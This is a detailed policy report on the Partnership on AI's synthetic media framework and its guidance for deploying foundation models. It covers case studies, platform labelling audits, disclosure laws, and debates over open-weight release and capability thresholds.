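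Hany Farid, who researches deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that voluntary guidelines "rarely work". He noted that companies outside the agreement, such as Stability AI, could still let people make abusive images. Farid wanted app stores and cloud companies, including Partnership members Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, to ban services that let people make sexual deepfakes of others without their consent. The framework classes app stores as builders but does not call for such bans.

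Farid also wanted watermarks to be compulsory, and some governments have since required some form of disclosure. According to Young and colleagues, South Korea has required notices on AI-generated content since January 2026, and California passed a law requiring hidden disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues think current technology cannot meet that standard. The Partnership had been more cautious in 2023, when it called durable disclosure an open challenge.

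### Satire, art and people who cannot consent

The framework treats satire as a responsible use and does not require satirists to explain how they obtained consent, so a comedian can fake a speech by a president without asking the president. But the practice on disclosure has no such exception. Boucher, a satirist, found the requirement to disclose hard to reconcile with parody, which often works because the audience briefly thinks it is real.

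Creators may disclose directly or indirectly "depending on the use case and context", which partly solves the problem. The comedian could put the disclosure in the metadata, or in a single frame of the video, without spoiling the joke. But viewers would probably miss it, and some might go on believing the speech was real.

The exception for satire is also missing from the practice on consent for media organisations, so a television channel that followed that practice literally would need the president's permission to show the comedian's video. The Partnership probably did not intend this, since it lists satire among the responsible uses, but the text has not changed.

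Leibowicz and Cardona suggested that satirists consider how powerful their target is, whether the target is a public figure and what harm might follow. They gave the example of a fake video of President Biden that mocks his gaffes but also touches on how to vote. The video could be genuine satire, or someone could be using satire as cover for sending voters to the wrong place. The three considerations help an honest satirist think the problem through, but a platform would still have to judge the likely effect on voters.

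Art raises a related problem, particularly when its subjects are dead or missing. WITNESS's *How much transparency does an artist need to provide* examined AI-generated portraits showing how children abducted under Argentina's dictatorship might look as adults. Under the exception for art, the artist did not have to explain how he obtained consent. WITNESS thought such portraits could still do unintended harm, for instance by confusing people about what a missing person looks like. It recommended seeking consent whenever a work uses a real person's likeness, though not as a strict requirement. If the person is dead or missing, it recommended contacting relatives or the estate. The 2023 text has no provision for such cases, but the Partnership's 2025 recommendations include similar advice on next of kin, estates and advocacy organisations.

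The framework works better for living people who need to stay anonymous. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* gave its subjects synthetic faces and marked each altered face with a halo. The subjects can consent, and the halo tells viewers about the alteration without identifying the subjects. Indirect disclosure needs more care. Young and colleagues suggest that verification sites show small images of the original material where possible, which in a film like this could expose the face the director wanted to hide. But the framework calls for builders to preserve privacy in their disclosure technology, so a director who followed its spirit would keep the original images out of the record.

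## How supporters applied the synthetic media framework

Eighteen organisations eventually supported the framework, and each contributed a case study about a problem it had faced with synthetic media. The Partnership added one of its own, for a total of 19.

| Published | Contributors | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Adobe, BBC, Bumble, CBC News, D-ID, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia, TikTok, WITNESS and the Partnership | Consent, transparency, and telling creative uses from harmful ones |
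| November 2024 | Meta, Microsoft, Thorn, Truepic and researchers at Stanford | Labels and other direct disclosure |
| 2025 | Google, Meedan and Code for Africa | Elections, abuse of women, and how users understand labels |

Supporters had promised a case study or analysis every year. The first ten joined in February 2023, so each should have written at least two by 2025, but the collection has only one from each. The Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, which introduced the last three studies, said the collection was nearing its end "in its current format".

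Contributors filled in a form, the Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study*, with headings that run from the organisation's background to the lessons it learned. They had to explain how the problem arose, what harm it could do and which difficulties they had failed to overcome. They also had to say whether they could measure how well their disclosure worked. Questions about internal disagreements were optional. They could choose which of the framework's principles to discuss, and whether to write about one hard decision or a general policy.

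### Two broadcasters and the same technique

CBC News, part of Canada's public broadcaster, wanted to interview a teacher who had lost tens of thousands of dollars to an online romance scam and had not told his family or friends. CBC normally blurs an anonymous source's face and alters their voice, which also hides much of the emotion. In the Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024), CBC describes how its producers found software that would replace the man with an invented person of about the same age while keeping his tone and expressions. The producers wanted to use it, but CBC's standards office refused.

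The office did not know what the software company would do with the original footage, which could expose the source. It also could not rule out that the invented face would resemble a real person, or that its features would help identify the teacher. Finally, the office reasoned that viewers judge people by their faces, so even with a label they would form an impression of a personality that was not the teacher's. CBC had no data on how many viewers would misunderstand a label, and was unwilling to take even a small risk of misleading them.

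*How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024), published by the Partnership on AI, describes a BBC documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous that altered interviewees' faces to hide their identities. According to Leibowicz and Cardona, the narrator told viewers about the technique at the start, and a caption appeared whenever an altered face was on screen. The BBC did not regard the public's limited knowledge of AI as an obstacle.

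Both decisions are compatible with the framework, which covers how to disclose a synthetic face but not whether a newsroom should use one. CBC decided that under its own journalistic standards, which it found stricter than the framework, and later ruled out AI-generated faces and voices for confidential sources. In the Content Authenticity Initiative interview, Leibowicz cited the BBC and CBC studies as clear examples of newsrooms using the framework to develop their own AI principles. CBC described a smaller role for the framework in its study, writing that the principles it applied were "entirely contained" in its existing standards.

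### Consent for the dead and the missing

D-ID, whose software animates photographs, wrote about a campaign against domestic violence in Israel. In the videos, five women who had died as a result of such violence appear to tell their stories and urge others to get help. The Partnership on AI's *How AI video company D-ID received consent to digitally resurrect victims* explains how the company and the campaign's organiser, Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech, handled consent when the women could not give it themselves. They asked each woman's closest relatives for permission and left out any woman whose family was divided.

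Relatives also helped write the scripts, and domestic violence experts advised on them. A law firm checked the right to use the photographs. Each woman introduces herself with "I was" and her name. The website and social media posts carried disclaimers. D-ID reports 10 million views in three days and a surge in calls to helplines, but gives no figure for the calls.

D-ID made the videos in 2021, two years before the framework appeared, so the framework did not produce this demanding standard of consent. Mlamdovsky Somech nevertheless said in the Partnership on AI's *PAI Celebrates 1-Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework* that the framework "guided us in engaging deeply with the victims' families". But in one passage of its own study, D-ID acknowledges that the framework did not fundamentally change its procedures. More usefully, D-ID also points out in the study that the framework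 needed advice on people who have died.

WITNESS, which had no product of its own, examined the artist Santiago Barros's portraits of Argentina's disappeared children. Barros used the image generator Midjourney to merge photographs of a missing child's parents into a picture of the child as an adult. If there was no record of the child's sex, he made one picture of a man and one of a woman. The photographs came from the public archive of the Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo, who have spent decades looking for their grandchildren. According to press reports, Barros did not ask the organisation or any relatives beforehand.

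Barros wanted to reach people over 46 who doubted their origins. Such a person might take seriously a false resemblance produced by the software. The Grandmothers praised the project but warned that only DNA matching could reliably identify a grandchild, and Barros later made his Instagram account private at their request.

Across 255 Instagram posts, only two hashtags, "#ia" (Spanish for AI) and "#midjourney", indicated to viewers that the portraits were synthetic. WITNESS knew of no actual harm, but it concluded that Barros, Instagram and Midjourney had all disclosed too little by the framework's standards. It suggested that Instagram could have added a visible label and a digital fingerprint for tracing copies shared elsewhere. WITNESS also criticised the framework, saying that its long list of disclosure methods, each with its own limitations, could overwhelm an artist working alone.

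### OpenAI's choice between three kinds of disclosure

OpenAI began serious discussions in early 2023 about how to identify images from its generator DALL·E. The Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024) describes the options. Metadata required few resources and was potentially visible to everyone, but a screenshot removes it. OpenAI thought a determined person could also evade a hidden watermark fairly easily. It therefore chose to build a classifier, a program that predicts from the picture itself whether DALL·E made it.

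In early internal tests, OpenAI's classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified images and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping and compression. But OpenAI would decide who could use it, so ordinary viewers would learn nothing from it. A classifier also adds no disclosure to an image, despite the study's title. The framework had asked builders to do their best to embed hidden signals in their output, but OpenAI had decided to start with the classifier.

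OpenAI became cautious after its classifier for AI-written text failed. It released the tool in January 2023 with an explanation of its limitations, but withdrew it in July because its accuracy was low and people might rely on it for important decisions. Leibowicz and Cardona singled out OpenAI's account of this as an example of the frankness they hoped for.

OpenAI complained that the framework gave no guidance on how to weigh conflicting goals, such as a method's durability against the public's ability to use it. It also said the framework did not cover who should have access to a classifier, though it acknowledged that the Partnership had worked on access to detectors elsewhere.

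The decision was already changing when the study appeared. Leibowicz and Cardona noted in March 2024 that DALL·E had begun to attach signed metadata that year. The Decoder's *OpenAI supports C2PA standard for AI images and publishes classifier* reports that OpenAI then opened the classifier to selected research institutions. In internal tests, the classifier recognised 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged under 0.5% of others. As with deepfake detectors, even that error rate could produce many false alarms on a platform where few images came from DALL·E.

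According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*, the company now uses both signed metadata and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google, and is previewing a public tool that checks for them. WITNESS had recommended such a combination in its case study. OpenAI had initially set aside both signed metadata and watermarking. It also faced pressure beyond the framework, having promised the White House in July 2023 that it would develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and visual content.

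### Labels on the platforms

TikTok introduced a switch for creators to declare AI-generated content. The Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* identifies the main difficulty as deciding how much editing should require a label. TikTok decided to require labels on content that AI had wholly generated or significantly edited. The company said it could detect and label much more of this content if toolmakers embedded more signals in their output.

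In May 2024, TikTok (2024) reported that over 37 million creators had used the switch since the previous autumn. This figure does not measure what share of AI videos had a label, because a creator who labeled one AI video and left fifty unlabeled would still be counted.

Meta also had trouble distinguishing minor edits from AI-generated content. It began applying a "Made with AI" label in May 2024, and photographers and other creators objected when minor edits triggered it. The Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, which summarizes several cases, reports that Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The new label is fairer to someone who has retouched a photograph, but it gives viewers less information because it can also appear on an entirely invented scene.

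Google noted in its study that when some content has an AI label, people may assume that everything without one is authentic. It therefore favours prominent labels where deception could do serious harm, along with information about a picture's age and source. Code for Africa described an advertisement that an opposition party broadcast without a label before South Africa's 2024 election. The advertisement showed a computer-generated burning flag. The president called it treasonous, and the argument about the flag drew attention away from the party's message. Code for Africa thought that disclosure could have limited the backlash.

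### Moderation before a video exists

Synthesia makes videos in which a synthetic presenter reads a customer's script. Most platforms look for harmful videos after upload, but Synthesia checks the script before generating anything. The Partnership on AI's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation* presents this as a second safeguard, alongside consent from the people whose likenesses the company uses. Synthesia sorts requests into three groups: obviously harmful, obviously harmless, and a "gray zone" with examples from sexual health and cryptocurrency. A script about cryptocurrency may be a lesson or part of a scam, so a list of forbidden words would not be enough.

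Synthesia has since published figures on its moderation. *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report* (Voica, 2025) announced the first of the company's yearly transparency reports. In 2025 Synthesia's automated tools reviewed more than 11.5 million items and removed 841,957 of them, about 7%, for breaking its rules, according to The Next Web (2026). These figures do not show how many harmful scripts the tools missed or how many harmless ones they blocked.

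The framework may have had little to do with this. Synthesia already had its own principles of consent, control and collaboration, which it recalls relying on when the field had no established governance templates.

Two studies from November 2024 dealt with child sexual abuse material, for which labels are almost useless. Researchers at Stanford pointed out that this material does harm as soon as someone makes it, even if nobody else sees it, and that offenders have little reason to disclose anything. Hidden signals can still help investigators and platform staff. Thorn wanted action earlier in the process, and called on developers to check their training data for abuse material and on sites that host models to remove those that can produce it.

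### What the Partnership learned from the cases

Leibowicz and Cardona drew seven practices from the first eleven studies. The most significant was that toolmakers should moderate content as well as platforms. They also wanted toolmakers to embed signals that platforms can read, and artists to label their work in ways that do not spoil it. Respeecher, which clones voices for films, had warned that an obvious label could break the audience's immersion. Leibowicz and Cardona largely adopted WITNESS's advice on consent.

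The later analyses put less weight on whether AI was involved. In its second round of recommendations, the Partnership on AI (2024) called for a better definition of a "material" use of AI, one that changes what the content conveys. It also wanted platforms to give context for content that didn't involve AI. Truepic's study illustrated why authentic material needs this context. To support prosecutions, Truepic and Microsoft had used Truepic's authentication technology to document over 500 attacks in Ukraine.

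In June 2025 the Partnership on AI published recommendations drawn from all 18 supporters' studies, grouped under seven themes. The recommendations include prominent labels for high-risk content and subtler labels for other content, regular research on how different groups of people understand labels, and strict disclosure laws for synthetic media in elections. Some are for governments, universities and philanthropic funders, which the original practices had not covered.

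In June 2025, the Partnership still had not issued its planned guidance on how synthetic something must be before it needs a label. It recommended instead that the industry set the threshold, which TikTok and Meta had needed from the start. It also advised companies to review their synthetic media policies every quarter, though it had not changed the wording of its own framework since 2023.

Supporters selected and wrote the studies themselves, and the 2025 analysis describes them as a "limited sample". Supporters were asked on the form to assess their disclosure, but few gave rates of labelling, removal or error, and OpenAI's accuracy figures came from its own tests. Leibowicz and Cardona reported that some contributors described a specific hard case while others acknowledged only a general tension between creativity and safety, although the Partnership's staff had pushed for more detail.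 The studies by CBC, D-ID and Synthesia suggest that supporters often explained how their existing practices fit the framework rather than changing them because of it.

### What happened when outsiders tested the labels

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested five platforms in 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested a single video on eight services, and only one told users the video was fake.

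Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and published the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

| Platform | Does it or its owner support the framework? | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes (Microsoft) | 67% |
| Pinterest | No | 67% |
| YouTube | Yes (Google) | About 50% |
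| TikTok | Yes | About a third |
| Instagram | Yes (Meta) | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

These should have been easy cases for the framework, because most of the tests paired a supporter's tool with a supporter's platform. All three toolmakers support the framework, as do the owners of four of the five platforms. Pinterest, the only platform outside the framework, did as well as the best of the others. The results give no sign that support makes a difference, though five platforms are too few to rule it out.

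According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's signals were readable. Instagram missed 90 of 105 images, probably including some that other platforms would have caught. These misses do not clearly breach the framework, which asks platforms to disclose only what they "confidently detect", so a platform that puts less effort into detection will have less to disclose.

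AI Forensics, a European research group, studied search results instead of posting its own material. About half of the TikTok results with synthetic images had a label. On Instagram, 23% did, but the sample was only 13 posts. TikTok may have done better here than in Indicator's audit because creators can label their own work. If Google is right that people trust unlabelled content more when labels are common, inconsistent labelling could make unlabelled fakes more convincing.

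In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found public detection tools at six of 13 companies and had fooled all but one of the tools.

Consent also caused a dispute. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, living people had to opt in before others could use their likeness, but historical figures had no such protection. Users made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In October, at the request of King's estate, OpenAI paused videos of him and said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it to block those figures' likenesses. D-ID had asked relatives first and dropped a woman from its project if they disagreed. OpenAI left families to object after the videos had spread, although the Partnership had advised toolmakers four months earlier to consult relatives or estates about people who have died.

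In November 2025, a month after Indicator's first audit, TikTok (2025) announced that it had become a sponsor of the Partnership and joined two of its steering committees. It also said it had published updates on how it followed the framework.

### Where law has taken over

Since September 2025, people in China have had to declare content they generate with AI, and platforms have had to display the declaration prominently, according to Xiong in *The Label Mandate*. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, now puts a notice on such videos. TikTok uses its switch to ask creators for a similar declaration, but in China the state requires it.

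The EU's labelling duties followed in August 2026. Under the AI Act, companies that provide generators must mark their output in machine-readable form, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. Fanpage Karma's *EU AI Act labeling rules from August 2026* explains to social media teams that uses such as brainstorming and translation do not automatically require a label, and that satire is not fully exempt. For obviously artistic or satirical works, the Act allows disclosure that does not interfere with the work.

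These rules resemble the framework's division between builders and creators, its two kinds of disclosure and its treatment of art. But the European Commission proposed compulsory disclosure of deepfakes in 2021, two years before the framework was published, so that duty did not come from it. Leibowicz told the Content Authenticity Initiative that legislators and agencies in the United States, Britain and Europe had incorporated the Partnership's guidance, and that it had "greatly shaped" the work of a US government group on synthetic content. She did not name any provision they had taken from it. The Partnership may well have influenced the discussion and its vocabulary, but there is no clear case of a law borrowing its text.

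The EU has gone further than the framework on sexual deepfakes. On 2 December 2026 it began to apply a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The framework asks toolmakers only to publish rules against such misuse and try to enforce them. The ban fits the argument from Stanford and Thorn that a label comes too late when making the image is itself the harm.

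## The guidance for deploying foundation models

In its 2021 white paper, the Partnership called for common safety procedures for deploying AI. Two years later it wrote such procedures for foundation models, the *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. The guidance is for model providers, the organisations that train these models and let others use or build on them. A provider describes its model on the Partnership's website and receives a list of practices to follow. The list is generally longer for more capable models and wider releases.

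### From shared protocols to a public draft

The Partnership on AI set up a steering committee on "safety-critical" AI in December 2022. The committee included people from the ACLU, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the Omidyar Network (a philanthropic organisation) and research institutes in Canada, the United States and Britain. In the summer of 2023, the Partnership published a statement, *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, that called on model providers to develop "Shared Protocols" with civil society and academics. AI companies had just made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The Partnership welcomed these but wanted more people to help turn them into working safeguards.

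Drafting began in April 2023 with a workshop that IBM co-hosted. Madhulika Srikumar, who ran the Partnership's work on AI safety, then led a working group through the summer. The web edition, the Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, names the group's 15 members. Besides two of the Partnership's staff, they came from:

- eight companies: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI;
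- five research and policy organisations: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, the Centre for the Governance of AI and The Future Society.

Unlike the Partnership's board, this group was not evenly split between companies and nonprofits. People from more than 40 institutions took part in the wider process. As it had with the 2021 white paper, the Partnership warned readers not to take the text as the view of any contributor or their employer.

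The Partnership on AI (2023) released the draft in London on 24 October 2023, a week before the British government's summit on AI safety. It took public comments until 15 January 2024 and expected to publish an updated version that spring. The announcement included eight messages of support, all from current or former members of the Partnership's board, its steering committee or the working group. They praised the process and the text, but none promised that a company would follow the guidance.

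### How a provider finds its list

A provider first chooses one of three capability tiers, using a few questions about its model.

| Tier | What it covers | Questions | Examples given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized Narrow Purpose | Models for narrowly defined tasks, with limited general capabilities and less potential for harm across contexts | Is the task or domain narrow and well defined? Are the capabilities less applicable elsewhere? Is the risk of misuse lower? | Music generators |
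| Advanced Narrow and General Purpose | Models that generate text, images, audio or video, for one task or many; also some narrow models for science, biology and other high-consequence fields | Is the output hard to tell from reality? Could the model help with impersonation, disinformation, or chemical, biological or cyber attacks? Does it work across contexts? Does it handle several media? | Voice cloning, image and code generators, GPT-4, Claude, Llama |
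| Paradigm-shifting or Frontier | Cutting-edge general-purpose models that significantly advance capabilities beyond the current state of the art | Is it significantly more capable than today's best? Does it greatly exceed current standards in size or computing? Does it show more self-learning than current AI? Does the provider let it run commands or act directly in the real world? | "Extremely large multimodal models" |

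A "yes" to any one question is enough to place a model in a tier. If a model seems to fit more than one tier, the provider should choose the higher one.

Anyone can apply this test without taking measurements, but the answers depend heavily on the provider's judgement because the Partnership does not say what counts as "significantly" more capable. The top tier also shifts over time because its first question compares a model with the current state of the art. GPT-4 was among the most capable models on the market in October 2023, but the Partnership placed it in the middle tier and named no existing model as frontier. A model that matches last year's best may therefore count only as advanced, even if it could help someone do serious damage.

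By contrast, a single "yes" to the question about acting in the real world would now put many ordinary models in the top tier. Products that let a model run commands were unusual in 2023, but AI agents now run commands routinely. In its November 2024 checklist for frontier models, the Partnership on AI was less strict and wrote that a model "could be considered" frontier if it meets at least some of the criteria.

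The provider then chooses among four release types:

- Open access: the public can get at least the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and sometimes its code and data. The provider may still charge for a commercial licence.
- Restricted API and hosted access: people can use the model only through a service with limits on use, such as a chatbot or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests. They never possess the model, so the provider can monitor and restrict them.
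- Closed development: only the organisation's own staff and a few outside testers can use the model, before any possible public release.
- Research release: the provider shares a model or demonstration in a restricted way to spread knowledge. Anyone who wanted to use it commercially would have to do significant further work.

A provider that plans to release a model in stages selects the current stage and returns to the guidance before the next one. It should also return after a major update, such as adding video to a text-only model.

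The Partnership wrote lists of guidelines for 11 of the 12 combinations of three model tiers and four release types, omitting the open release of a frontier model. The lists draw on 22 guidelines, which cover research and development, the periods before and after deployment, and effects on society. Five apply to a specialised model in closed development, and all 22 apply to a frontier model with restricted access.

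Most guidelines have a "baseline" level, which is the suggested minimum, and a "recommended" level, which goes further. For the workers who label data or check a model's answers, the baseline practices include pay above the local living wage, and the recommended practices include surveying the workers to find out what needs improving.

### Two models side by side

If a company wants to publish the weights of a voice-cloning model, 19 of the 22 guidelines apply, because the model is advanced and open. If a company wants to sell access to a chatbot far more capable than anything on the market, all 22 apply, because the chatbot is a frontier model with restricted access. The main baseline practices for each follow.

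| Stage | Voice-cloning model (advanced, open) | Chatbot (frontier, restricted) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Look for new risks; secure the model against theft and tampering; set rules on when not to release a model | The same, and also forecast the model's capabilities, start with smaller versions, and write a "pre-systems card" on the planned data, tests and safeguards |
| Before release | Evaluate the model internally and let outside researchers test it; have experts try to make it do harm ("red-teaming"); test whether further training can undo its safety features; assess effects on human rights | Evaluate and red-team it too, giving outside testers enough access, computing and time; choose independent red-teamers; try the model in limited settings; assess effects on human rights |
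| At release | Publish "key ingredients" such as computing, size and approach to training data, along with test results and limitations; guide developers; forbid harmful uses in the licence; build in safety features that people cannot easily remove | Publish similar information, except ingredients or test findings that are too risky to share; guide developers; publish terms of use; check who users are, limit their requests and filter content |
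| After release | Follow public feedback; accept incident reports and notify regulators of critical ones; decide in advance when to stop hosting the model or change its licence | Monitor use; keep retesting the safeguards; handle incidents in the same way; decide in advance when to restrict, suspend or retire the model |
| Throughout | Pay data workers properly; take feedback; report environmental effects; provide ways to label synthetic media | The same, and also support outside audits and disclose severe risks to the labour market |

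The two providers differ most in what they can do after release. If fraudsters misuse the chatbot, its provider can close their accounts or withdraw the model. The voice-cloning company can take the weights off its site, but it cannot recall copies others have downloaded, as the Partnership acknowledges in a note. The company has to prevent most misuse before release, which is why its baseline includes testing whether someone could undo the safety features.

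One of the guidance's baseline practices may be impossible to follow at present. The Partnership asks open providers to build in safety features that nobody can easily remove or bypass, but it acknowledged in its November 2024 checklist for open models that research on such features was still at a fairly early stage. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, offers thousands of versions of advanced open models whose guardrails people have deliberately removed. Read literally, the baseline would rule out publishing the weights of almost any advanced model. The Partnership plainly did not intend that, since it supports responsible open release.

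### Open release of frontier models

A provider that selects "frontier" and "open access" gets two short paragraphs of advice instead of a list. The Partnership recommends that providers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they are confident they can manage the risks. It says open release may become viable later if someone demonstrates adequate safeguards, but it does not specify which safeguards would suffice or who should judge them.

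The Partnership on AI (2024) gave its reasons in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was consulting the public on open models. It argued that releasing a model's weights is irreversible and that monitoring the model afterwards is difficult. Frontier models can also develop dangerous capabilities that nobody expected.

In the same submission, the Partnership opposed special restrictions on open models in general. It wanted regulators to look at marginal risk, the risk that open release adds to what closed models already pose. For example, if a fraudster can get an equally convincing script from a closed chatbot, an open model that writes such scripts adds little danger. The Partnership thought specific limits were justified only if the best available evidence showed they were necessary and proportionate.

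These two positions are hard to reconcile. By the Partnership's own definition, a frontier model has capabilities that people have not yet tested in use, so nobody can have good evidence of its marginal risk. The advice to restrict it at first is a defensible precaution, because a provider can release the model openly later but cannot undo an open release. But a regulator that followed the NTIA submission strictly might lack the evidence to require the same precaution by law.

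Supporters of openness dispute that restricted access is safer. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* calls it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight, proprietary control can prevent society-wide harm. Its signatories argue that public access and scrutiny make technology safer and that hasty regulation can concentrate power. AI as Normal Technology's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* introduces a policy brief on whether people overstate the risks of open models and undervalue their benefits.

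Part of the objection applies to the Partnership's guidance, although neither text is about that guidance, which is not law and recommends only a temporary restriction. Under the Partnership's advice, independent researchers need the company's permission to examine a new model closely when people understand it least. The baseline on outside evaluation reduces this problem, though the company chooses the evaluators.

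People who worry more about misuse could call the advice too weak. IAPS's *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* summarises a paper led by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper acknowledges that open models allow outside oversight, speed up progress and spread control over AI, but warns of a growing potential for misuse. The Partnership's advice covers a model only while that model is ahead of the field. According to Transformer, the most powerful open models are about 15% behind closed ones in performance and may keep catching up. A company that publishes weights a year after a rival launched a similar closed model follows the advice, but the public still gets the same capability. The delay helps only if people use it to prepare defences, as guests at the Partnership's 2019 dinner on GPT-2 had concluded about withheld research.

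At the time, the advice also placed little burden on Meta, the main corporate supporter of open models. The Partnership had put Meta's Llama in the middle tier, so the company could keep publishing the model's weights. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president at Meta and vice-chair of the Partnership's board, praised the draft's treatment of open release.

In August 2024 the Partnership's chief executive and the president of Mozilla defended openness in a joint article, Finlay and Surman's *Innovation & Safety Are Products of Open Source* (2024). But the Partnership repeated its cautious advice on frontier models that November.

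### New duties for adapters, hosts and application developers

Commenters on the draft pointed out that providers are not the only ones responsible for safe deployment. Once a company publishes a model's weights, others modify it, host it and build products on it. On 11 April 2024 the Partnership held a workshop on this with GitHub, a website where developers share code. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) counts about 1.6 million repositories on the site with open-source AI components.

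Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024), in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, described the results that July. The "value chain" is the network of organisations that bring a model to its users. It includes suppliers of computing and data, model providers, and three groups that policymakers often overlook:

- adapters, who train an existing model further for a particular purpose, as the makers of Meditron did when they adapted Llama for medicine;
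- hosting services, such as Hugging Face and Civitai, where people download models or run them online;
- application developers, who build models into products.

Srikumar and colleagues used the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent to show how these groups can share the work. The provider can screen its training data, and both the provider and the adapter can filter the model's output. A hosting service can act against models tailored to make such images. An application developer can detect the images and let people report them, and a social media platform can limit their spread. If one group fails, another may still prevent some of the harm, but each may also assume that another is dealing with the problem.

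In November 2024 the Partnership turned this work into a checklist for advanced open models. It has 15 measures: ten to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. Under the checklist, model providers should screen training data for child sexual abuse material, and could offer restricted access before they publish the weights. Adapters should add safety measures suited to their use of the model. Hosting services could set up a consistent process for complaints about models. Application developers should label AI-generated content and watch for misuse. Hosts and application developers should act against users who break their rules.

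The division makes sense because it reflects what each organisation can see. A host that runs a model for its users can monitor them much as an application developer can. If it only offers the model for download, it cannot see what people do with it on their own computers, so the Partnership asks it to respond to reports of abuse instead.

The Partnership acknowledged the drawbacks. A host that reviews models before upload might become a publisher rather than a neutral platform. Licences that forbid harmful uses conflict with the norms of open-source software and are hard to enforce. They may also push people towards models with fewer restrictions, and so reduce investment in the safest ones. Anyone who runs an open language model can skip the step that watermarks its text.

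The new checklist covers more organisations but is weaker in other ways. It has no baseline level, and the Partnership describes many measures as things an organisation "can" or "could" do. It also leaves out the earlier guidelines on data workers' pay, human rights and environmental effects. The older list is still on the website, so the voice-cloning company can find two different descriptions from the Partnership of what a responsible open release involves.

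Two other checklists came out at the same time. The one for frontier models with restricted access keeps all 22 guidelines. The Partnership on AI's checklist for closed frontier models has only eight, and none of them concerns the period after deployment. The Partnership now used "closed" both for models still in testing, for which this would be reasonable, and for models that a company builds into its products without releasing them. A model of the second kind could determine what millions of people see on a social media platform, yet the checklist has no guidelines on monitoring it, reporting incidents or planning for its withdrawal.

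### Comparison with developers' own safety frameworks

The largest developers were writing their own rules at about the same time. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company described dangerous capabilities in advance, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, and linked them to stronger safeguards. Under the first version of its framework, OpenAI rated models from low to critical in several areas of risk and would deploy only those rated medium or lower after safeguards.

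The Partnership set no capability thresholds of this kind. Its tiers determine which list a provider gets, but no level of capability triggers a particular safeguard or halts a release. In 2025 *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a progress report for the Partnership by Pratt and Tanjaya, still described how to assess capability and where to set thresholds as matters of debate. The Partnership does ask frontier providers to set their own clear thresholds for severe risks to the labour market, but passing one only means that the provider should disclose the risk.

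The guidance recommends many tests but doesn't define what counts as passing them. After an evaluation, the provider should address the risks it found and adapt its plans. If red-teamers found that a new chatbot could plan attacks on hospital networks, the company might add a filter that stops half of these requests. It could then argue that it had followed the guideline, since the Partnership does not specify how well a safeguard has to work. Under a framework like OpenAI's, the company would have to rate the remaining risk and withhold the model if the rating was too high.

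The Partnership asks each provider to set its own rules for when not to deploy a model, which a company could do by adopting a framework like Anthropic's. The closest the Partnership comes to a general rule is its advice against releasing frontier models openly at first. It also recommends a "safety case", a written explanation of why a frontier model is safe enough to develop, but this is not part of the baseline.

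The guidance is much broader than the companies' frameworks, which concentrate on a few catastrophic risks from their own most capable models. It also covers bias, privacy, working conditions, human rights and the environment, and includes advice for providers of less capable models. Its breadth may partly explain why it has no thresholds. Srikumar said at the launch that the guidance bridged different outlooks on risk in the AI science and ethics communities. People who disagree about which dangers matter most can more easily agree to evaluate a model than agree on which result should stop its release.

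The companies' frameworks also have a weakness, because each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks since publishing them. A company would find it harder to quietly relax a threshold it had agreed on with other companies and civil society groups. All three companies had staff in the Partnership's working group, so the group was well placed to try to set such a threshold.

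### What the progress reports found

With the draft, the Partnership announced a group that would publish yearly examples of how organisations applied the guidance, similar to the case studies on synthetic media. The Partnership on AI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page lists six publications from October 2023 to November 2024, and none is a case study of this kind. There is no public list of companies that have adopted the guidance. The best evidence of uptake is the progress report by Pratt and Tanjaya, which covers what providers disclose about their models' effects after release.

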